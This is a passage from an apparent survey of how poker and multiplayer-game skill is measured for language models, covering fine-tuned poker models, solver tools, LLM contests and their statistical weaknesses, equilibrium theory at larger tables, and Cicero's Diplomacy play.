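Training changes the model itself, so any improvement is in the model rather than in an outside program. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of solved situations for training. Its test has 1,000 situations from before the flop and 10,000 from after it, all from six-player games. The answers come from published GTO Wizard strategies and a free solver.

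They left out hands with more than two raises before the flop and sampled flops equally from 11 types. They kept only hands for which the solver takes one action more than half the time, and they balanced the test so that each type of action is the right answer equally often. Without that balance, a model that always folded would have scored nearly 90%.

| Model | Right action | Right action and bet size |
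|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B after training | 81% | 78% |

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, easily outscored GPT-4 after training on about 110,000 other solved situations. GPT-4 had no such training. Llama's higher scores also led to better play against weaker versions of the same model. Zhuang and colleagues saved copies at three stages of training and had them play 50,000 hands against each other. The final copy, which scored 78%, beat the copy that scored 66% by 248 mbb/hand and the copy that scored 59% by 509 mbb/hand.

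But the final copy lost to GPT-4 by 222 mbb/hand. The match lasted only 1,000 hands with no correction for luck, so its standard error was probably several hundred mbb/hand. The result therefore can't establish which model was better.

GPT-4 made 15 donk bets in the match, which means betting first after calling in the previous round, and it won all 15 hands. This pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because with a 60% chance of winning each hand, GPT-4 would have won all 15 in only about one in 2,000 matches. Donk bets are rare in near-equilibrium play, so they hardly appear in the training data, and Llama had not learned how to respond to them. Zhuang and colleagues describe GPT-4's donk bets as bad plays that a competent opponent would punish.

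This is a general weakness of learning from a solver's answers. The solver can calculate a reply to a strange bet, but a model trained on situations that good players reach has few examples to copy. Training on the solver's most frequent action also teaches a model not to mix its actions. PokerBench can't detect this, so a model could score higher while playing more predictably.

### A model trained for three-player tournaments

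In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a model for Spin & Go, a short online tournament that begins with three players and stacks of 25 big blinds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional between 2018 and 2020. After 10 hours of training on one graphics processor, the model matched both his action and the amount in 80% of held-out decisions.

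The model then trained for another 10 hours on 270,000 hands from a solver, mixed with 50,000 of Maugin's, and was rewarded for choosing the action to which the solver gave the highest value. The final model matched the solver 78% of the time, with bets within half a big blind counted as correct. It beat the version trained only on Maugin's decisions by 132 ± 72 mbb/hand (95% interval) over 10,000 hands.

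The best-known result comes from the earlier version, which beat Slumbot by 134 ± 129 mbb/hand over 30,000 hands. The interval runs from 5 to 263, so the model might barely beat Slumbot or might beat it by more than GTO Wizard AI did. Maugin and Cazenave did not test the final version against Slumbot. They list a win of 158 ± 49 over 10,000 hands for PokerGPT, another trained language model. That margin of error, like AlphaHoldem's, looks far too small for uncorrected heads-up results.

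SpinGPT also needed a hand-written rule to beat Slumbot. The match used stacks of 200 big blinds, eight times the 25 it had trained for, and at first it lost heavily because it kept going all-in. Maugin and Cazenave then replaced every all-in bet with a bet of two-thirds of the pot or a raise to three times the opponent's bet. The result reflects both the trained model and this rule. It is still impressive for a small model, but the failure without the rule suggests that the model had learned how to play 25 big blinds without learning the reasons behind those plays.

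Dai and colleagues tried to teach the reasoning as well as the actions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on about 5,000 decisions with explanations, then rewarded it for choosing actions that a CFR solver rated highly. Over 100 games of Leduc poker, its loss to a near-equilibrium program fell from 68.5 chips to 34.

The explanations improved more in style than in accuracy. On Dai and colleagues' scale from 0 to 2, the score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model's explanations discussed odds and ranges as a professional would, but still got many of the facts wrong. A version rewarded for winning instead of for agreeing with the solver did badly in Leduc, losing 103.5 chips to the same program.

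### Solvers as tools

Dai and colleagues then gave the model a solver to consult, in a system called ToolPoker. The model begins its reasoning and writes a query describing the situation. A single call returns the solver's action and supporting figures, such as the chance of winning and the opponent's likely range. The model adds these to its reasoning and gives its answer. An earlier design with a separate tool for each figure would have required several calls per decision, with more chances for an error to spread.

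The model first learned to do this by copying examples that contained correct queries and replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for a valid query, the right format and a final action that matched the solver's.

ToolPoker plays only Leduc poker and limit hold'em, so its results say nothing direct about the no-limit game. These are its results against near-equilibrium programs, in chips over 100 games:

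| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc poker | Limit hold'em |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | −68.5 | −101 |
| Trained without a solver to consult | −34 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3 | −5 |

ToolPoker also beat three programs trained by reinforcement learning, by 1 to 18 chips in Leduc and by about 60 chips each in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues say it lost slightly to the near-equilibrium programs because it occasionally made mistakes in calling the tool. That is plausible, but 100 games are too few to distinguish a loss of 3 or 5 chips from a draw.

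The solver alone would also come close to a draw against another near-equilibrium program. A language model that relayed the solver's answers perfectly would score the same, about zero, and any mistake in relaying them could only lower the score. ToolPoker's result is therefore evidence that a small model can learn to call a solver reliably and follow its answers, but it adds no evidence about the model's own strategic skill.

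The model might contribute something of its own in its explanations. GPT-4.1-mini gave ToolPoker's reasoning almost full marks, but the tool had supplied the odds and ranges, so high marks for accuracy mostly show that the model copied them correctly.

In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had the language model help the solver instead of the other way round. Some solvers, including Libratus, group similar hands, and a common way to judge similarity is by average chance of winning. This can group a mediocre pair with a hand that is worthless now but may become a flush, although the two require different play.

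In Li and Huang's system, the language model reads a description of the game and proposes features that matter, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one. It scores every hand on each feature from 0 to 1. An ordinary clustering algorithm groups hands with similar scores. CFR then computes the strategy, so the language model never chooses a bet.

They tested the groupings on two situations from the turn that Brown and Sandholm had released with Libratus. With 100 groups, the strategy was up to 62% less exploitable than one based on the average chance of winning. They measured exploitability with an exact best response, so frequency mistakes count in full. However, the average chance of winning is a fairly simple baseline, and two situations are a small sample.

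Li and Huang also invented a betting game about rovers crossing different terrain, so that the model could not have read about its strategy. The model's groupings again beat those based on a single measure of strength. These results are good evidence that a language model can understand which differences between hands matter, even if it plays those hands badly.

### Programs written by language models

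A language model could avoid many of its weaknesses by writing a poker program. Code can read the cards correctly, draw random numbers and run CFR. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) tests this by having models write programs that play each other at six-player tables. Each model gets five rounds to improve its program.

According to the project's documentation, *huskyholdem bench*, the programs are written in Python and each game lasts 1,000 hands. Programs are ranked by total winnings. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, wrote the most successful one. The better models' programs generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker models' were more defensive.

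This measures the programs only relative to one another, because none of the published results include a fixed opponent of known strength. Luck also has a large effect on any single game. If the hands vary as much as the uncorrected ones in Pluribus's matches, the standard error over 1,000 hands is about 240 mbb/hand. Kumar and colleagues average several trials to reduce the error. They could easily reduce it much further, because a finished program can play a million hands without another call to the language model.

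*CodeClash* (2025), a broader software-engineering contest, uses the same poker engine for one of its games and again compares the poker programs only with each other.

More recent work comes closer to the methods behind Libratus. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to have Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the central part of CFR. The model could change how regrets add up over time, how they determine the next strategy, and how the algorithm averages the strategies. CFR+ and Linear CFR differ from the original CFR in these parts. The system judged each version by its exploitability in small games. The researchers supplied the rest of the solver, so this tests whether a model can improve an algorithm rather than build a poker program from nothing.

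Coding agents have built a complete game-playing program for Connect Four. *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline* (Baybar, jsherwood and Kaplan, April 2026) gave agents three hours to write and train one using AlphaZero, a self-play method that succeeded at chess and Go. Claude Opus 4.7's programs sometimes received a higher rating than an external solver. But unlike poker, Connect Four has no hidden information, so its programs don't need ranges or balanced bluffs.

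No one appears to have published the result of a match between a poker program written by a language model and Slumbot or GTO Wizard AI. This is not evidence that models can't write a competitive program. CFR is a well-documented algorithm, and as of late 2026, coding agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Such a program would also be much easier to evaluate than a language model, because it could report its exact probabilities at every decision and testers could apply both AIVAT and local best response. The scores would measure the program's strength at poker and the model's skill as a programmer. They would not measure how well the model itself plays, since a model could write an excellent solver and still lose 132 mbb/hand when it plays without one.

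### The computing cost

Li and colleagues contrast PokerSkill, which needs no training, with programs that took millions of core hours. That is fair for Libratus, but the Pluribus blueprint took only 12,400 core hours, at an estimated cost of $144. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill costs about 30 cents a hand, so it reaches $144 after about 480 hands. The comparison also leaves out the high cost of training GPT-5.5, although that training serves many other purposes.

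Solvers keep getting more efficient. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a solver that, in the same time, reached about one-seventh the exploitability of PokerRL, an open-source program. The test used a small river situation and switched off several features that would have made the new solver faster.

Training a small model takes little computing power compared with either approach. SpinGPT's two training stages took 20 hours on a single graphics processor, not counting the original training of Llama or producing the solver's answers. The rules in PokerSkill need almost no computing power when run without a language model, yet they matched the unaided GPT-5.5, which cost about $1,500 for 5,000 hands.

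A coding agent could use that $1,500 to rent about ten times the computing power that produced the Pluribus blueprint, at the 2019 prices Brown and Sandholm used. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason not to run the experiment.

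## How can strength be judged with three or more players at the table?

Equilibrium play can't lose on average in heads-up poker, but this guarantee fails with three or more players because a player's losses no longer go to a single opponent. Two-player zero-sum games also have interchangeable equilibria, which games with more players lack.

Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, and Ann plays her half of one while Bob plays his half of the other. Ann's strategy earns at least the value of the game whatever Bob does, and Bob's strategy holds her to at most that value. She earns exactly the value, so neither can gain by changing strategy. If two teams compute equilibrium strategies separately, their programs therefore still form an equilibrium when they play each other.

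### Equilibria that don't fit together

Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate what goes wrong with more players. Each player secretly picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

Three players stand on a clock face, each trying to maximize the distance to the nearest rival. Standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, as is 1, 5 and 9, or 2, 6 and 10. Suppose one player picks 12 from the first equilibrium, another picks 5 from the second, and the last picks 10 from the third. The player at 12 is only two hours from the player at 10, and could move to half past one to be three and a half hours from both rivals. The three positions therefore do not form an equilibrium, even though each player chose theirs from one.

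A shared convention for choosing an equilibrium would solve the problem. Pluribus had something like one in training, because the same self-play run produced all six strategies, but strangers at a poker table have no reason to choose the same equilibrium.

### Moving chips between two opponents

The same thing happens in three-player Kuhn poker, a real but tiny poker game. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The players then take turns to check or bet one chip, and once someone has bet, the others can only call or fold. The highest card still in play wins.

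Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, worked out a whole family of equilibria for this game by algebra. Player 1 always begins with a check. Player 2 can then choose from a range of betting frequencies, all of which earn player 2 the same amount, but the choice moves chips between the other two players. These are the results in 96ths of a chip per hand:

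| | Equilibrium: player 2 never bets first | Equilibrium: player 2 bets a quarter of 1s and 2s, and every 4 | Mismatch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Player 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Player 3 | +4 | +5 | +5 |

Moving from the first column to the second increases player 1's loss by 50%. Player 1 has made no mistake, and no change of strategy would earn more against these opponents. Player 2 earns the same in both columns and so has no reason to prefer either. A win rate in this game therefore depends partly on another player's arbitrary choice.

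The last column shows the lemonade problem in poker. In some equilibria player 3 bluffs with half of the 1s and none of the 2s, and in others with half of the 2s and none of the 1s. Here player 2 uses a strategy from the first type and sometimes calls with a 2 to catch a bluff with a 1. But player 3 uses a strategy from the second type and never bluffs with a 1, so all of those calls lose to a 4. Player 2 loses 3/96 of a chip per hand instead of 2/96, despite playing an equilibrium strategy.

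Player 2 can avoid this loss by bluffing equally often with 1s and 2s, which guarantees a result of −2/96 as long as the others also play strategies from the family. Szafron and colleagues give no such guarantee against other strategies. They found the family by comparing the solutions that a sampling version of CFR produced from different random seeds, so two teams running the same algorithm could easily end up with programs that play different equilibria.

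### Collusion

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that opponents cannot collude in heads-up poker. At a larger table they can, and a Nash equilibrium offers no protection against it. The equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy *alone*, so two partners may still gain by changing together.

Players can sometimes collude without leaving equilibrium. If players 2 and 3 in Kuhn poker agree to split their winnings, player 2 can raise their combined profit from 2/96 to 3/96 of a chip per hand, all of it at player 1's expense, just by picking the second column of the table over the first. Both partners are still playing equilibrium strategies, so checking their decisions for errors would find none.

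Cruder forms of collusion are easier to spot. Partners may avoid betting their strong hands against each other (soft play), or one may deliberately lose chips to the other (chip dumping). At its six-player tables, Softmax compares how much each player gives up to each opponent with how much that player gives up to the rest of the field. It reports suspicious pairs but doesn't penalize them, which seems reasonable because such a statistic can't distinguish a secret agreement from a bad habit that happens to benefit one neighbour.

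### What self-play still guarantees

Even without these problems, finding an equilibrium for many players is hard, as a small example shows. Two players each pick left or right. They win 2 chips each if both pick left, 1 each if both pick right, and nothing if they differ. If a third player joins who makes no choices and pays whatever the others win, the three-player game is zero-sum, but it has exactly the same equilibria as the original two-player game, which was not zero-sum.

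Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. Brown and Sandholm note that no known algorithm solves those two-player games in polynomial time. With three or more players, the best methods guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

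CFR still runs on such games, and two of its guarantees still hold. First, average regret falls towards zero, so in the long run each player does as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the others' actual play. Second, CFR eliminates any action that is always worse than some alternative, then any action that becomes always worse once those are gone, and so on. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, avoiding plain errors such as calling with the lowest card or folding the highest determines 21 of the 48 probabilities that make up a full set of strategies.

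But low regret is a weaker property than equilibrium. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) state the standard result that when every player has low regret, their play over the whole run approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would have gained by committing in advance to one fixed strategy, given what everyone else did in each round. It is called "correlated" because the players' choices need not be independent of each other.

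If the two players in the left-right game alternate in step, both choosing left and then both choosing right, they average 1.5 chips each. Always picking left would have earned 1 and always picking right 0.5, so neither player has any regret. Each player's average strategy is half left and half right. If they play these strategies independently, they average only 0.75 chips each, and either could raise that to 1 by always picking left. The average strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though the play they came from had no regret. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, as proved in the section on Libratus.

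CFR still found approximate equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker and produced Pluribus. Without the guarantee, the evidence that the method works at larger tables has to come from results.

### More than one distance from equilibrium

With two players, exploitability measures a single strategy and can be reported as one number. With three or more, how much a player could gain by switching to a best response depends on every other player's strategy, so the measurement describes all the players' strategies together.

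The players' possible gains can also be combined in more than one way. NashConv is their sum, while the best-response gap is the largest of them. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a change of strategy cuts one player's possible gain from 1 to 0 and raises another's from 1 to 2, which leaves NashConv unchanged but doubles the best-response gap. The paper also mentions vulnerability, MacQueen and Wright's 2023 measure of how much a strategy loses when the other players change theirs. One could instead treat all the opponents as a team, which brings back a two-sided zero-sum game, but a strategy designed to withstand five colluding opponents would probably be much too cautious against opponents who play independently.

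The choice matters because search during play, which made both Libratus and Pluribus strong, can move a set of strategies further from equilibrium. Li and Huang tested this on small three-player games. When the searching player adopted whatever strategy the search returned, the best-response gap grew by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc. With the safe search method from two-player games, it did so in 29% and 2% of cases.

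They then proved a limit on the damage. In poker without a casino fee,

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + ε.

A is what the searching player could have gained in the subgame by improving on the blueprint, and ε is how much of that gain the new strategy misses. M is the total that the opponents could gain in the subgame by best-responding, beyond what the blueprint allowed them. A program can calculate the limit after each search and return to its blueprint if the limit is too high. In the tests, this check accepted no harmful changes, though in Leduc it rejected about 12% of the harmless ones. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the search.

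This guarantee is the first of its kind for independent players at a larger table. It concerns only the change from the blueprint, so even a poor blueprint can pass every check. Li and Huang have tried it only on miniature games.

In six-player hold'em, researchers can measure how many chips a player wins from a particular set of opponents. Nobody can report how far the player's strategy is from equilibrium, and people would disagree about which distance to report.

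### Are the contests long enough to rank anyone?

Four contests between language models have used tables of six to ten players. Two of them, Vals AI's Poker Agent and the five-day PokerBattle.ai event that o3 won, appear in the section on luck. The other two are in *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) and *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models on several games. None of the four includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

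| Contest | Seats | Models | Hands | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Poker Agent | 10 | 17 | 20,000 in all | GPT 5.2 |
| PokerBattle.ai | 9 | 9 | 3,799 per model | o3 |
| Poker Arena | 7 | 7 | 1,000 in all | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Interactive Benchmarks | 6 | 6 | 5,000 in all | Gemini 3 Flash |

PokerBattle.ai is the easiest to check because its results are in dollars, with a big blind of $20. According to TechRadar, o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. Over 3,799 hands, those winnings equal 483, 443 and 379 mbb/hand. Each model had a bankroll of $100,000, which tbreak mistakenly gives as the starting stack. The models sat down with $2,000, or 100 big blinds, as Pluribus's opponents did, and topped up as they lost. The earlier estimate of each win rate's standard error, about 140 mbb/hand, is therefore reasonable.

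o3 was very probably a winning player at that table, but it is unclear whether it was better than Claude or Grok. Confirming a true gap of 40 mbb/hand between o3 and Claude would take roughly 750,000 hands from each. The observed gap was $3,050, and in a single hand Gemini 2.5 Pro put 500 big blinds, or $10,000, into a pot with two queens when o3 held two aces. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the full record of the event, also considers 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions.

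Vals AI did more to control for luck. Its games last 100 hands, and it began with ten models playing the same ten sets of shuffled cards in ten different seating orders. Each model added later played at least 50 games. In a fifth of the deals, Vals AI reused an earlier game and put the new model in another's seat to compare their play with the same cards. In one such comparison, one model won 467 chips with a pair of aces and another lost 72 on the same hand, a difference of more than two and a half starting stacks.

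The ratings come from TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for games with many players. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty, and updates both after every game according to the finishing order. Vals AI multiplies the results by 40, so a new model starts at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 333. GPT 5.2 finished at 1,131.8 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 1,090.3. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, that gap means GPT 5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. Detecting such an edge reliably would take roughly 300 to 400 games, and the whole benchmark had 200. Vals AI calls GPT 5.2 a "recovery" after GPT 5.1, which placed seven positions below GPT 5, but these differences may be noise.

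Another problem with rating models by finishing order is that it rewards caution more than a cash game does. A model that loses all its chips is out for the rest of the game, and survivors rank by what they have left. A player who folded every hand would lose about 15 big blinds in forced bets over 100 hands and finish with 85 of the original 100, ahead of every model that had lost more than that. Gemini 3 Flash placed third with what Vals AI describes as a tight, unaggressive style, which may be good poker or may just suit the format.

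Poker Arena is the smallest of the four and describes its limits most openly. The abstract describes "50 sessions of 1,000 hands", but 1,000 was the total, with 20 hands in each session. Models started each session with $1,000, and the big blind rose from $10 to $100 over the 20 hands. By the last five hands, a starting stack was worth ten big blinds, so a few late all-in bets could decide a session.

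Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 over the 50 sessions, with a 95% interval from $6,720 to $26,351, and Kimi K2 lost $12,558, with an interval from $6,693 to $18,206. For the other five models, the interval includes zero, and Singla and colleagues call the middle of the ranking a statistical tie. Claude's lead over Grok 4, in second place, is about two standard errors, which is only just enough to establish first place.

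In Interactive Benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash won 318 ± 424 mbb/hand. The ± 424 appears to be the spread between ten separate tables of 500 hands, because hands as variable as Pluribus's would produce a spread of about that size. The standard error of the overall average would then be about 134 mbb/hand, which puts the win 2.4 standard errors above zero. This is only suggestive evidence of skill, because Gemini 3 Flash was the best of six players and the top player would be expected to come out ahead by luck alone.

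Longer contests are possible. *Game Arena* gave each of ten models 180,000 hands, 47 times as many as in PokerBattle.ai, and dealt every hand twice with the players' cards swapped. But its matches were heads-up, a format in which each pair of models can play separately.

### Who else is at the table

The other difficulty is that a win at one table may not carry over to another, and better statistics would not solve this. At PokerBattle.ai, for example, Llama 4 played more than 60% of its hands, rarely folded and sometimes bet as if it held cards it didn't have. It lost its entire $100,000. The combined winnings of o3, Claude and Grok were $99,128, nearly as much as Llama 4 lost.

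Most of the money available to win came from Llama, which played terribly, though it didn't necessarily go directly to those three. Van der Hoeven reports that other models identified Llama as weak and tried to get into pots with it, which also drew them into large pots with each other. A model good at finding the weak player could finish first while playing poorly against everyone else. Without Llama, the ranking might have been quite different.

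None of the four contests includes a strong poker program or a human expert, so a ranking can't be converted into a level of skill. Interactive Benchmarks does test the language models against two trivial players, one that always folds and one that always goes all-in, and the models beat both. This shows that they have at least some skill, which was not really in doubt for recent models.

Livschitz's reading of the PokerBattle.ai record is a kind of expert judgement. She found that the best models' play before the flop was close to that of regular online players. After the flop, they thought about their own two cards instead of their range, drew large conclusions from a few hands, and rarely bluffed on purpose. Much of this matches the charts and explanations from heads-up tests, so the weaknesses probably don't come from the multiplayer format. Her description doesn't measure how many chips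 these models would lose to her.

Poker Arena tries to supply a reference by scoring each model on nine separate skills. For bet sizing, for example, it sorts a model's bets into seven size ranges and compares the proportions with those in published solver solutions. If p is the model's share of bets in each range and q the solver's, the score is

1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over the seven ranges).

A model can get full marks on this measure by betting the right sizes with entirely the wrong hands. The score for mixing strategies also measures only how varied a model's actions are, not whether it mixes them correctly. Singla and colleagues describe the solver figures as indicative baselines, and the figures are not reliable enough to be used as much more than that.

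The skill scores are also based on little data. Grok 4 has the highest score for bluffing, 0.83, based on six bluffs, four of which worked. By the paper's own rule, a reliable score needs at least 20. The paper says that the judge for this category comes from a model family with no contestant, but the judge is GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 is playing. Claude Opus 4.6, which won the most chips, came fifth on the average of the nine scores. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that a single leaderboard misranks the models. It could as easily mean that an equally weighted average of the nine scores is a poor guide to winning at poker. With only seven models, the correlation between the two rankings (0.57, p = 0.18) is too weak to show which explanation is right.

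### One model among five copies of a strong program

Pluribus's matches suggest a better test. One language model could play at a table with five copies of a strong program and be scored as Brown and Sandholm scored Elias and Ferguson, with AIVAT and a Control copy of the program that replays the same seat. AIVAT works well here because the program supplies exact probabilities for five of the six seats. A score of zero would mean the model did as well as the program would have done with the same cards against the same opponents.

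The test would be affordable. Brown and Sandholm's version had a standard error of about 15 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,500 mbb/hand after both corrections. About 7,000 hands would then give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 50 mbb/hand. Running the model would cost around $2,100 at the 30 cents per hand that GPT-5.5 cost in heads-up play, and probably less, because a sensible player at a six-player table folds most hands immediately. A program as fast as Pluribus could play both versions of every hand in about 80 hours on one machine. Wilder play produces noisier results, so a weak model would need more hands, but it would presumably also lose by more.

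Replaying the cards has worked before. In 2007, at the University of Alberta's First Man-Machine Poker Championship, two professionals played duplicate deals of limit hold'em against a program called Polaris. Phil Laak finished $2,670 ahead and Ali Eslami $2,275 behind. Together they were $395 ahead over 3,990 duplicated hands, a margin that was not statistically significant. A six-player test could go further, because the Control makes no calls to the language model. Testers could replay each deal with the Control dozens of times and average the results, which would remove most of the noise from its side of the comparison.

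A clear loss would show that the model makes mistakes against those opponents, and how much it loses per hand as a result. If the program were Pluribus, the model's score could be compared with those of Elias, Ferguson and Loeliger, who lost 40, 25 and 5 mbb/hand. With another program, professionals would have to take the same test before the score could be compared with human play. No multi-player ranking of language models has a human reference point like the one for Pluribus.

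The test can't measure a model's distance from equilibrium. A model could lose chips because it plays its part in one equilibrium while the five copies play theirs in another, like player 2 in the last column of the Kuhn table. I don't expect this to explain much of a language model's loss today, because these models play so predictably, but it would be a serious objection to treating a small loss as evidence of weakness. Repeating the test with two or three independently built programs would help.

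Five unchanging copies would also not punish frequency mistakes, just as GTO Wizard AI does not in heads-up play. One remedy is to train an opponent to beat the player under test. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this with Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits on banknotes. It scores the exploiting agents in each of three seats. Training such an opponent usually takes millions of hands, which is cheap against a program but would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars against a language model at 30 cents a hand.

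A language model's score against five poker programs would not predict its winnings against weaker opponents, where identifying a weak player such as Llama 4 may matter more than avoiding small errors. Seating one program with five language models would at least measure how much a strong player wins from them.

No one appears to have run the test with a language model. Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code, but they published pseudocode for its main parts, and its blueprint took little computing power to produce. GTO Wizard's engine can play at larger tables, although its public benchmark doesn't use them. Maugin and Cazenave trained SpinGPT for three-player tournaments but played it against Slumbot heads-up.

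In the closest published experiment, Xia and colleagues mixed language models, rule-based programs and a CFR program at six-player tables for 10,000 hands. A small language model they had trained for the purpose won 158 mbb/hand, the CFR program won 12, and GPT-4o lost 82. If results varied from hand to hand as much as Pluribus's did before correction, the standard error is nearly 90 mbb/hand, so even the trained model's win could be luck. The CFR program is also a doubtful stand-in for Pluribus, because it barely broke even at these tables.

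The results include an "exploitability" for each player, which for GPT-4o is 12.5 mbb/hand. This can't be the most that opponents could win from GPT-4o, because its opponents in the same experiment won 82 mbb/hand.

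## Can the same comparison be made in Diplomacy, Werewolf and Pokémon battles?

Heads-up poker works well as a measure of strategic skill because strong specialised programs are available as opponents, the theory of two-player games defines good play, and testers can remove most of the luck. Diplomacy, Werewolf and Pokémon battles each lack at least one of these advantages.

| Game | Best specialised programs | Standard of good play | Ways to reduce luck |
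|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up hold'em | Superhuman | Low exploitability | AIVAT, repeated deals |
| Pokémon battles | Close to top human players | Low exploitability, but nobody can measure it | Many battles |
| Diplomacy | Top 10% of an online league | None agreed | Many games, replayed positions |
| Werewolf | None of known strength | Only for stripped-down versions | Many games |

### How Cicero plays Diplomacy

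Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. The game has no dice or cards.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in English. Noam Brown had previously helped build Libratus and Pluribus, which learned only from self-play. That method doesn't suit a game with allies, because programs that train together can settle on conventions that no human shares. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, even without messages. Bakhtin and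 colleagues suggest that Pluribus avoided this problem because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

Cicero therefore started from human play. It learned from 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages, to predict what people do given the board and the conversation. A planning algorithm called piKL then assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. A player's modified payoff is

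u(π) − λ × D(π, τ).

Here π is the player's strategy for the turn, u(π) is its expected value, and τ is the predicted human strategy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets how strongly the player sticks to human habits. The strategy that maximizes this payoff gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's value against the other players' current strategies. Suppose people attack in a certain position one time in ten, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding still. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicts an attack 23% of the time. With λ = 0.02 the figure is 94%, and with a very large λ it stays near the human 10%. Like CFR, piKL repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results.

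Cicero uses a smaller λ for its own final move than for its predictions. It predicts that other players will behave like people, but it can depart from the usual human move when that move is poor.

The planner controls the language model through intents, which list the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it is trying to get the recipient to make. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model writes a message asking Italy for support. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

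Replies also change Cicero's plan. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack, so it sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. piKL calculates whether breaking a promise would benefit the player who made it, and Cicero has no separate lie detector.

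### Cicero's results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

Cicero averaged 25.8%, compared with an equal share of one seventh, or 14.3%. This comparison is more useful than the one Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize, that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. The seven scores in a game sum to 100%, so Cicero's average determines the average of the other six players.

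Forty games is a small sample. Since every score lies between 0 and 100%, the standard error can't be more than about 7 percentage points. It was probably well below that, because many games end with the score divided among several players. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an equal share is therefore good evidence that it was better than the average league player, but the evidence for its exact rank is weaker.

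The test was also easier in some ways than those Libratus and Pluribus faced. The players didn't know they were facing a program, so they couldn't look for its weaknesses. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods would be harder for Cicero. The results support the claim of "human-level" play in their title, but they don't show that Cicero is superhuman.

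Cicero did well without lying much. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generally told the truth about its plans. Its messages may not have been its main strength, though, as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy.

### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

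Duffy and colleagues built software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. The model under test always plays France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each model plays 20 games. Its score combines how long it survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins.

Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6 and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. As in poker, the fixed opponent lets us compare models that never play each other. But Devstral-Small is a weak opponent, so a high score against it doesn't show how a model would do against Cicero or a good human player.

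The instructions also had a large effect. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play much more aggressively, it won nine of ten games as France instead of three. A low score may therefore reflect a passive default style that a better prompt could fix.

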